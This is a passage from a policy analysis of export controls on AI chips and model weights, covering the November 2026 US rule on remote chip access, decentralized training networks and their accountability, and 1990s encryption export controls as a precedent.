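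BIS left this position unchanged for a long time. At the end of May 2026, it reminded exporters that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applied. But according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), the reminder did not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop existing uses.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Using a loophole is normally lawful, but BIS now seems less willing to concede that earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful. Morrison Foerster finds that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. Their legality is presumably most doubtful where an operator acquired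 chips for one particular Chinese company, since that comes close to selling the company the chips.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule still controls the movement of chips, but the need for a licence now depends on whether the data centre receiving them will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on American chips.

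"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a tiny number for frontier training. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount at which the old Diffusion Rule began to control weights. Garcia Herrero judges that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

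Several other provisions make the control harder to outgrow or outlast:

- BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that operators have linked to work as one. (Whether a developer could train across sites with much looser connections is a separate technical question.)
- An operator that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence for the change, even if it was not the original buyer.
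- Putting an American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't free it. The EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.
- Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so some rentals may continue. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could presumably go on renting chips to decide which videos people see. But the chips' owner would need a licence before ByteDance trained a large language model on them.

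Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export system.

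Malaysia's government was quick to show that it was cooperating. Within a week of the rule taking effect, it was advising data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice did not cover Chinese customers in general, but it discouraged business in Malaysia with companies that another government had blacklisted. The US government would want similar help from a country where an American developer had moved to escape US controls.

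### The effect on Chinese developers

Nvidia had begun limiting these rentals before the government did. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that in early November Nvidia was holding its overseas cloud partners to a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. A supplier can do this without a new law, so a developer that has quarrelled with its government would have to worry about suppliers as well as officials.

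The most specific forecast of the damage concerns Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told reporters in late November that Moonshot expects the gap to double to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times). It may keep some, since BIS may grant some licences. The sources are also unnamed, and a Chinese company that wants the rule softened has a reason to describe the harm as severe.

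Z.ai's missed deadline is weaker evidence than it first appears. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of the sources blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's improved defences against distillation. The chip rule is cited only as a further threat, which could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, built on a model about a quarter the size of the one it had planned.

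Later reports have so far added more forecasts. Ahmed (2026), published on 27 November as *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months behind competitors in its headline. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, so nine months would be a setback but hardly a collapse. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is gloomier, and it too attributes the problem to both the crackdown on distillation and the chip rule.

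It is too early to measure the rule's effect on releases. Existing data centres have until February to get their licences, and on Moonshot's usual schedule K3's successor would not be due until about January.

The rental market has reacted sooner. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks the prices, says in Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026) that Asian operators with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US". The 7 percent fall is small for a market that may be losing its main customers, which suggests that other buyers want the chips or that many Chinese tenants haven't left yet.

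Further restrictions may follow, as American lawmakers want to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*).

### How much carries over to weight controls

Alibaba and ByteDance moved training runs abroad easily. They needed only a contract with an operator that had suitable chips, and didn't have to reincorporate, sell themselves or persuade thousands of employees to emigrate. An American frontier developer could also train at a distance, but would find the move harder because it trains on a larger scale than its Chinese rivals and may not find enough spare chips in one place.

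A developer escaping a weight control would be defying its own government, whereas Beijing wanted the Chinese companies to succeed. Beijing could have ordered their overseas training to stop at any time, because their executives, offices and most of their engineers were within its reach (its draft controls on AI exports may give it a more formal way to do so). Suppose Alder, the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples, trained its next model in Johor so that it could publish it against US law. The computers would be abroad, but the company and its staff would still be in the United States, where the government could forbid them to publish and prosecute them if they did.

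Beijing's tolerance had limits, since China has its own import controls on Nvidia chips. According to Ferreira's headline, Moonshot circumvented both those and the American export controls. Renting chips abroad does not breach the import controls, because no chips enter China. If the US account of Moonshot's purchases is right, Moonshot got round its own government's rule and stayed in business, though Beijing had an obvious interest in forgiving a company that had just produced a leading model. The US government would not have that reason to forgive Alder, because Alder's offence would be releasing its model.

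The rule may also push some Chinese developers to move their headquarters abroad, as Manus did, because it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is based. Moving would not easily free them from the rule, since BIS expects data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. Given what happened to Manus, the founders would also have to expect trouble from Beijing.

The US government can interfere with a training run that has little connection to the United States, which is encouraging for any government that wants to enforce a weight control. The developer can be Chinese, the data centre Malaysian and the customers anywhere, but the operator still depends on American technology. It will want the next generation of chips in a year or two, so the threat to withhold them is serious even after the current ones are installed. The US government could in principle use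 the same method against its own developers, by requiring a licence for any data centre that trains models for a company that has broken a weight control, but it has written no such rule. The November rule wouldn't stop Alder from training in Malaysia today, and it exempts American companies from the new licence requirement there. Alder would lose that exemption if it moved its headquarters to Dublin.

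But this power was slow to take effect. About 19 months passed between the tightening of chip controls in April 2025 and the rule on remote access, long enough for three major releases at Moonshot's usual pace. A developer that wants to publish a model in defiance of a ban needs to finish only one training run.

The rule also covers only training. A Chinese company now needs a licensed data centre to train a large closed model in Johor, but no comparable control applies to the finished weights. If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on weights instead of deleting it, the company might have needed US permission to bring the model home. K3's weights have been public since July, and cutting off Moonshot's chips will not remove existing copies.

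## Training networks spread across borders

The Chinese developers that trained in Johor depended on data centres at known addresses, and the US government could pressure their operators. In decentralized training, computers in many places train one model together over ordinary internet connections. If a developer could spread a training run this way over many small sites in many countries, no single operator or host government could stop it.

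*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In the first, a company trains a model across several data centres that it controls, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In the second, many unrelated people pool their computers, ideally with nobody in charge. Pooled training is harder for a government to control, because a company's multi-site run still has an owner whom a court can find.

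### Why training usually happens in one place

Developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips. In the simplest method, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. After every step, the groups exchange their proposed changes to the weights, average them, and each apply the result. In a data centre, the chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

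Training a model on many chips requires very fast connections between them. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and of links between servers at tens of gigabytes per second. An internet connection typically carries hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of what the links between servers carry, and has far longer delays.

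A full update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it over a line of 1 gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes. If the training run needed 200,000 steps with an exchange after each, a site would need about ten years just to send its updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

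Ordinary training also requires every machine to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip stops them all. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, failures stopped the run 419 times in 54 days. Data centre operators keep spare machines and restart the run from a saved copy. Machines in a volunteer network may leave every few minutes, so the run would hardly advance between restarts.

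### The DiLoCo method

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange updates far less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication, set out this cycle:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many local steps, typically 500.
3. Each site calculates the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now. This difference sums up what the copy learned in all 500 steps.
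4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared copy. It has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds.
6. The sites receive the updated copy and start again.

If θ is the shared set of weights and θᵢ is site *i*'s set after its local steps, the average difference across *k* sites is Δ = (1/*k*) Σ(θ − θᵢ). Subtracting Δ from θ would average the sites' copies, but Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum.

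The copies drift apart while the sites work alone, and an average of models that have drifted too far may be worse than any of them. The drift did little harm in the experiments. With eight sites and an exchange every 500 steps, a model of 150 million parameters predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made its score only 2.9 percent worse. But these models were tiny, and training becomes less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI calculates from a later study that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, which is a long extrapolation, a network would need six times as much computing as a single data centre.

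If sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, training the model with 100 billion parameters would take 400 exchanges. Each site would spend about a week sending updates instead of ten years.

Compression reduces this further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounding each to 2 bits. Participants saved what they had left out and added it to the next round, so that small changes were eventually sent. The compression made updates more than 146 times smaller than at 4 bytes per parameter, or about 73 times smaller than at 2 bytes. The 200-gigabyte update would shrink to 2.7 gigabytes and take 22 seconds to send, and a site would spend less than three hours sending updates over the whole run. Each site would also have to download everyone else's updates, so the real delay would be longer,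 but still tolerable.

Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, divides the model as well as the data among participants. Each participant holds only a few of the model's layers and sends its intermediate results, compressed about a hundredfold, to the participant holding the next layers. People with ordinary gaming graphics cards can therefore help train a model too large for any one of their machines.

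Developers have not tried all these techniques together or at the largest scale, and most of them reduce quality somewhat. Epoch AI still thinks they would allow much larger training runs, and expects chip supply to be the tighter limit.

### The main runs

Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, trained INTELLECT-1 in the autumn of 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 10 billion parameters, trained in 42 days on 1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Thirty contributors in five countries on three continents supplied the computers, with at most 14 servers, or 112 Nvidia H100 chips, working at once. The servers trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates. Each exchange typically took under two minutes when all the servers were in the United States and almost eight when they were spread around the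 world. The model scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which placed it between the two smallest versions of Meta's first LLaMA. Those were trained conventionally on the same number of tokens.

INTELLECT-2 began with a finished model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so volunteers contributed only to the last part of its training. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025, *INTELLECT-2*) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Volunteers' machines, more than 800 by Epoch AI's count, produced the attempts. A central cluster used them to update the weights, then sent out the new 62-gigabyte version in about 14 minutes. The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster. This kind of training suits slow connections because a machine can make useful attempts with a version of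 the model that is a few steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the new model outperformed QwQ-32B, but Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed worse.

Nous Research, another start-up, trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on its Psyche network with participants it had approved. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, on which random guessing would average 25 percent.

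Covenant-72B did much better, even though anyone with the right hardware could join. Covenant AI trained it on a network called Templar and reported the results in March 2026. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, about 17 at a time, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. A program ran quick checks on every participant's updates, tested some on sample data, and used the results to choose which went into the model. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Better training data may explain some of Covenant-72B's advantage, since Llama 2 dates from 2023.

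The newest of these models, Pluralis-8B, is small, but ordinary people could help train it. Avraham and colleagues reported in July 2026 that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, took part in the 40-day run. The machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have.

### The distance to the frontier

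A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The table gives this estimate for the four models trained from scratch on pooled networks.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3×10^23 |
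| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3×10^22 |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 had taken about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest pooled training runs. The computing used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

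The runs in the table suggest that the networks fell behind this schedule in 2026. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1 had two years earlier. If frontier training kept growing at its usual pace, the gap between it and the networks has widened to a factor of several thousand. The networks' growth rate is based on so few models that one big run could change it substantially.

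A single donated cluster can already handle a larger training run than the networks have. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model of 535 billion parameters in August 2026, using chips paid for by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the expected end date of the main phase. The run occupies 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems for about three months and needs about 2.7×10^24 operations, nearly six times as many as Covenant-72B, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Prime Intellect has also returned to conventional methods for some of its work, training INTELLECT-3 in one place.

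Epoch AI used two older projects to estimate how large the networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, had enough power at its peak to do about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what it took to train models of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for their computing, runs on equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum would buy an AI data centre that could train a model with 3×10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much people will spend when a network pays them. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized training to reach the frontier this decade.

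Controls on the weights of frontier models would not yet apply to any model these networks have trained. The US AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations, about 200 times the number used to train Covenant-72B. A training run on a network as powerful as Folding@home would also have stayed below that threshold.

### Who is responsible for a pooled run

No government is reported to have tried to stop one of these runs, so it is hard to say how a court would divide responsibility. But every run has had identifiable organisations behind it.

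Prime Intellect is based in San Francisco, and courts can reach it as easily as any other company there. It raised $130 million in July 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, and sells its services to more than 6,000 customers, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Its investors and customers would all expect it to obey a court order. The company also ran the software that assigned tasks to INTELLECT-2's volunteers and the servers that sent out the weights. It planned to replace the task software with a decentralised system.

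Pluralis controls admission to its network through a program that must approve each machine. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", which seems true of the contributors. But Pluralis's servers saved copies of the model during training, so the company could presumably assemble the full weights.

Covenant AI rewards its participants through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs, but its training updates passed through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. Anyone can download the finished weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Either company could close an account on a government's orders. The organisers could look for another host, so losing an account would probably delay a training run rather than prevent it.

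The people who supply the chips are harder to identify. Jaghouar and colleagues thank the contributors to INTELLECT-1, including companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, but many appear only under online nicknames. Covenant AI counted its participants by blockchain ID. A government could still forbid its residents to take part, and most companies with racks of B200 chips would comply. The remaining participants could continue, because the software allows machines to leave during training, but losing several at once can set the run back. When four of INTELLECT-1's 12 servers dropped out together, the team had to return to a saved copy of the model. An order in a country with a third of the machines might therefore interrupt a run without ending it.

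It is also unclear what offence a participant would be committing. Under a rule like the Diffusion Rule, sending unpublished weights of a model above the threshold to a participant in another country would be an export. An update isn't a full set of weights, but anyone with the previous version can use it to produce the next, so a careful drafter would cover updates too. A run that anyone may join arguably publishes its model as it trains. That would help its organisers under current US law, which excludes published material, but under a ban on publication they could be breaking the law from the first exchange. A Pluralis participant who has only ever held a few layers could say that she never had a model to export. The law would have to forbid taking part in the run to cover her.

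A network with no organiser would be a much bigger problem. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had built one, although several projects wanted to. They warn that such a network could train or run a model with no obvious person to hold accountable and no way to switch it off. Somebody would still have to write the software and choose the training data, and could face prosecution at home, but arresting that person wouldn't stop the machines.

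None of this gives an established frontier developer much reason to use a pooled network. If Alder, the San Francisco company in the earlier examples, organised one, its executives would be as responsible for the run as for one in Texas. Alder could instead use DiLoCo to connect large data centres rented in Ireland, Norway and Malaysia, so that it could keep training if one of the three governments turned against it. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a run of this kind across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build much bigger single sites first. Alder would still need American chips in every country. BIS would also have to decide whether sites that exchange an update every half hour count as one data centre under the November 2026 rule.

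### What governance researchers propose

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that a government can find the largest training runs, because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) calls this assumption "increasingly fragile" and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if the new methods keep improving. Mueller, the paper's most sceptical witness, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so a government could control it only by controlling computer networks in general, which he considers unrealistic.

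Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic. They point out that DiLoCo lets people use scattered chips but doesn't reduce the number of chips a model needs, so export controls on chips remain useful. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement the networks make, and will probably stay ahead. The figures for 2026 support their view so far.

They worry more that a developer might divide a large run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold. They recommend that cloud companies check who their customers are, watch for signs of large-scale training, and share information with one another, since each company sees only its own part of the run. They also mention controls built into the chips, and they thought work on all of these measures was going too slowly.

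Researchers disagree about controls on networking equipment. Some have proposed restricting its sale so that buyers can't join chips into large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Ramiah and colleagues, who call the value of such limits "increasingly questionable" because training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between machines. Kryś and colleagues would consider controls on the links inside a server and on the speed of a chip's memory. These two positions are compatible, because DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites, but each of Covenant-72B's participants still needed eight chips with fast links between them. Pluralis has shown that a network can train without even those links, but only for a small model.

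Kryś and colleagues don't want governments to suppress pooled training outright. They write that it could let the owners of private data, such as conversations or car telemetry, contribute that data without handing it over, and that it might keep a few companies from controlling AI. If the networks stay far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve, governments may not need to intervene.

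### Publishing a finished model is far easier

Training a model across borders takes months, many expensive chips and constant coordination, but spreading the finished weights takes one upload. A copy of the 100-billion-parameter model is 200 gigabytes, the same size as a single uncompressed update, so it would cross the same line in 27 minutes and would need to do so only once. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take only about 12 hours at 2 bytes per parameter. The person who downloads the weights doesn't need to know who trained the model or stay in touch with anyone.

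A developer that wants to escape a ban on publishing model weights has little use for a training network, because it can train in one data centre, as it does now, and needs only to get the weights out of the country. Decentralized training would help more against a law that limited training itself or required a licence for large clusters.

People who only want a capable open model also have better options. Covenant-72B roughly matched a model that Meta had released almost three years earlier. The best open-weight models from ordinary companies were only months behind the frontier. Kryś and colleagues expect pooled training to matter more if those companies stop publishing their weights, because anyone who wanted a new open model would then have to help make it.

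## Encryption software written abroad in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government tried to control the export of encryption software. Anyone who has such software can copy it, as with a finished AI model. These restrictions are the closest historical parallel to controls on model weights. They lasted for years and cost American companies sales, which gave the companies a reason to look for ways around them.

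### The American rules

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an attacker with no better method has to try possible keys until one works. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities. Sameer Parekh, who ran the Californian software company C2Net, said in *Interview with Sameer Parekh* that such keys could be broken in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has about 3×10^26 times as many possibilities, far too many for any computer to try.

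Until the end of 1996, US law treated most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition. Exporters needed the State Department's permission under the statute that also covers weapons, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Products limited to 40 bits could generally move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains. Encryption of any strength was legal to use in the United States, so many companies sold a strong version there and a weakened one abroad.

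On 30 December 1996 the Clinton administration transferred control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) issued new regulations. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a spare key. Officials wanted this because they feared they would no longer be able to tap the communications of terrorists and criminals.

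The new regulations also restricted people. Section 744.9, which Field (1997) quoted on a mailing list, barred any "U.S. person" from giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, with the intent to help them develop strong encryption abroad, unless the government granted a licence. The term covered American citizens and permanent residents wherever they were, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Section 744.9 would be an obvious model for a rule on AI training.

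### PGP leaves the country on paper

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and privacy activist, wrote the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in the early 1990s. Copies spread around the world over the internet, and the US government investigated him for possible export violations for three years before dropping the case in 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so anyone could legally carry PGP's source code, the text a computer turns into a working program, out of the country on paper.

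In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) described rebuilding an early version of PGP in Germany by scanning a book from MIT Press. A bigger effort followed in 1997, when PGP's makers published version 5 in 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a Norwegian activist, Ståle Schumacher, and some friends bought the set in the United States and took it to Norway to scan. More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours on the job, according to Financial Cryptography (2008).

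By then somebody had already put the American electronic version on a Dutch server, presumably illegally, and Europeans could download it from there. The scanning was still worth the trouble to companies and to anyone afraid of prosecution, because it produced a legally obtained copy.

Network Associates, a large American security company that had bought PGP's maker, tried to build a business on this in March 1998. A Swiss firm, cnlab Software, developed an international version from the published code, and Network Associates' Dutch subsidiary sold it. *Export Laws Challenged by Sale Of Encryption Software Abroad* (Markoff, 1998) quoted William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, as saying that his department would be "looking at this very closely". Reinsch conceded to the Los Angeles Times that the company had not technically broken the rules if it had supplied only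 published source code. *PGP to be sold abroad* (Rodger, 1998) reported his argument that reselling the program from the Netherlands would still be a crime if at least 25 percent of it was American. Asked whether the United States could reach a foreign national, he said, "Sometimes we can, sometimes we can't".

Nobody reported a prosecution. Weil (1999) reports in *U.S. allows PGP crypto exports* that the government gave Network Associates a licence in December 1999 to export full-strength PGP to most countries. With the licence, the company no longer needed the Swiss arrangement.

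A developer could not export a frontier model by printing its weights. At 1,000 numbers to a page, a model with 100 billion parameters would fill 100 million pages, about 17,000 times as many as PGP. If BIS applied the approach of its encryption rule to weights, controlling electronic files but exempting print, the exemption would be almost useless to a developer, though its lawyers could still argue that the exemption showed the rule made no sense.

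### Canadian projects without American programmers

Canada placed no significant restriction on exporting freely available encryption software, which made it a convenient base for volunteer projects. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Calgary, included strong encryption, and the project's website gave the reason as "because we can" (OpenBSD). *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis, 1999) states that everyone who worked on the encryption did so outside countries with restrictive laws.

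Niels Provos, a German studying in Michigan, contributed to OpenSSH, OpenBSD's program for logging in securely to remote computers. To work on it, he crossed the border to Windsor, Ontario, and submitted his code from a computer lab there (Daemon News' *How SSH was freed*). Section 744.9 covered foreign students only while they were in the United States, so it did not apply to him in Canada. The rule also applied to American citizens abroad, so an American classmate could not have avoided it by making the same trip.

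The American programmer John Gilmore founded FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt internet traffic on computers running Linux, but Canadians in Canada wrote the software. The project refused code from American citizens and residents, "not even small bug fixes", because one contribution might let the US government claim authority over the whole program. FreeS/WAN's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* warned Americans that "your brain is considered US territory" wherever they were. The project let them report bugs on its public mailing list, which it regarded as protected speech, but advised them not to write to the developers privately.

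FreeS/WAN's policy of refusing contributions from Americans kept the software clear of US law but turned away many capable programmers. According to EncycloReader, the Linux developers later adopted a different program for the same purpose that Americans could contribute to. A frontier AI developer that followed FreeS/WAN's policy would have to do without most of its existing staff.

### C2Net, Sun and RSA

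C2Net sold Stronghold, a program for running secure websites. It combined the free Apache web server with SSLeay, free encryption software that Eric Young and Tim Hudson had written in Australia. Parekh put together the first version for customers in the United States. In September 1996, C2Net announced that UK Web, a company in Leeds, England, would sell a 128-bit version to the rest of the world for £329, while American rivals were exporting 40-bit products (C2Net (1996)).

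By the time of his interview with Dennis, Parekh had moved all of the programming abroad. Nine of C2Net's roughly 14 workers were still in the United States, where they handled sales, marketing and documentation. He would not say which country the programmers were in, because he feared that David Aaron, the US envoy whose job was to persuade other countries to adopt similar controls, would put pressure on that country. He said no official had contacted the company.

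Sun Microsystems, a much larger Californian computer maker, had a harder time. In May 1997 it announced that it would sell 128-bit encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company that was 10 percent owned by Sun and had been founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme. Distributors in other countries would ship the product, so it would not be exported from the United States (Bank (1997), in *Sun's Selling Of Encryption To Skirt Policy*). Elvis+ had worked from a protocol, or technical specification, that Sun had published two years earlier.

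The Commerce Department began reviewing whether Sun had given the Russians technical help. In July the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, asked for the source code. *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, by the law firm Steptoe, described the plan as risky but not plainly illegal. Officials might have argued that publishing the protocol was an export of technical data, but Steptoe doubted that this argument would survive a constitutional challenge.

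Sun missed its August shipping date and was still waiting the following March. *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System* (Clark, 1998) reported that Sun's lawyers thought it could sell the product without permission, but that the company, a major supplier to the US government, wanted to be a "good citizen". The government had held up the sale for nine months without making any finding against Sun. C2Net had no government contracts to protect, and Parekh said he had no other business for officials to threaten.

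RSA Data Security, a Californian company whose encryption methods were standard in the industry, held talks with Commerce for months before it announced a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999. It hired Young and Hudson to run the technical side, and their first product, based on SSLeay, could use keys of any length. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999) reports that Commerce had approved the plan on condition that RSA used no American technology or personnel to make the product. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said that moving production offshore was the only way to compete abroad with firms such as Baltimore, an Irish-British rival (Tech Monitor).

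US officials were least concerned about SSLeay, which had the least American content of the three products. It had been Australian from the start, whereas Elvis+ had followed Sun's specification and PGP was American code.

### Who relocated

None of these American companies moved its headquarters. RSA, Sun and Network Associates each arranged for a foreign subsidiary or partner to supply one product, and kept their main business at home. C2Net went furthest by moving all its programming abroad, but its president and most of its staff stayed in California. When someone on a mailing list raised the idea of operating from Anguilla, a Caribbean tax haven, Parekh (1997) replied that he would have to renounce his US citizenship.

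The closest case to a relocation came after the US government kept Sun from selling the Elvis+ software. Humphrey Polanen, the executive behind Sun's plan, resigned to start a security company in Europe with Alexander Galitsky, the Ukrainian-born engineer who founded Elvis+. They planned to hire much of the Russian development team. Tech Monitor reported that the company, TrustWorks, set up in Amsterdam and later expanded into Britain. The US government could not stop Galitsky from taking his own work from Moscow to the Netherlands.

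OpenBSD began in Canada, so it doesn't count as a relocation. FreeS/WAN is closer to one, because an American based it abroad to avoid American law, though he recruited Canadians rather than moving an existing team.

### How much encryption foreigners were making

American companies complained that the controls cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. The best-known figures come from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which counted 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany. At least 167 used algorithms that the survey classed as strong, a category that excluded DES, the ageing 56-bit standard. The survey also counted 512 foreign companies, including both manufacturers and distributors.

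Hoffman and colleagues extended an existing database by posting a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, reading trade publications and searching the web. They found most of the new products on web pages, so some of the 22 percent increase may reflect better searching. They also counted every product equally, regardless of how many users it had. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed campaign group, paid part of the cost, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which was then selling PGP through its Dutch subsidiary. The people behind the count wanted a high number, though none of this makes the count wrong.

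The survey is better evidence that encryption was available abroad than that US controls had created a foreign industry. A government advisory group's account of Brokat, a Stuttgart company, comes closer to showing an effect of the controls. Brokat began in 1994 and won its first business by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption accounted for at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped a foreign company enter a much larger market than the one the US government was trying to control.

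In early 1996, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. But it also found that customers often could not tell the difference and bought the weaker products anyway.

Congress had requested that year's National Research Council report, which was written by a 16-member committee chaired by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted the government to immediately make 56-bit DES easy to export, then raise the limit as technology improved. It also warned that strict controls would make foreign competitors more likely to fill the gap. Because the committee included people from intelligence as well as computer scientists and lawyers, its support for relaxation carries more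 weight than the industry's.

### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

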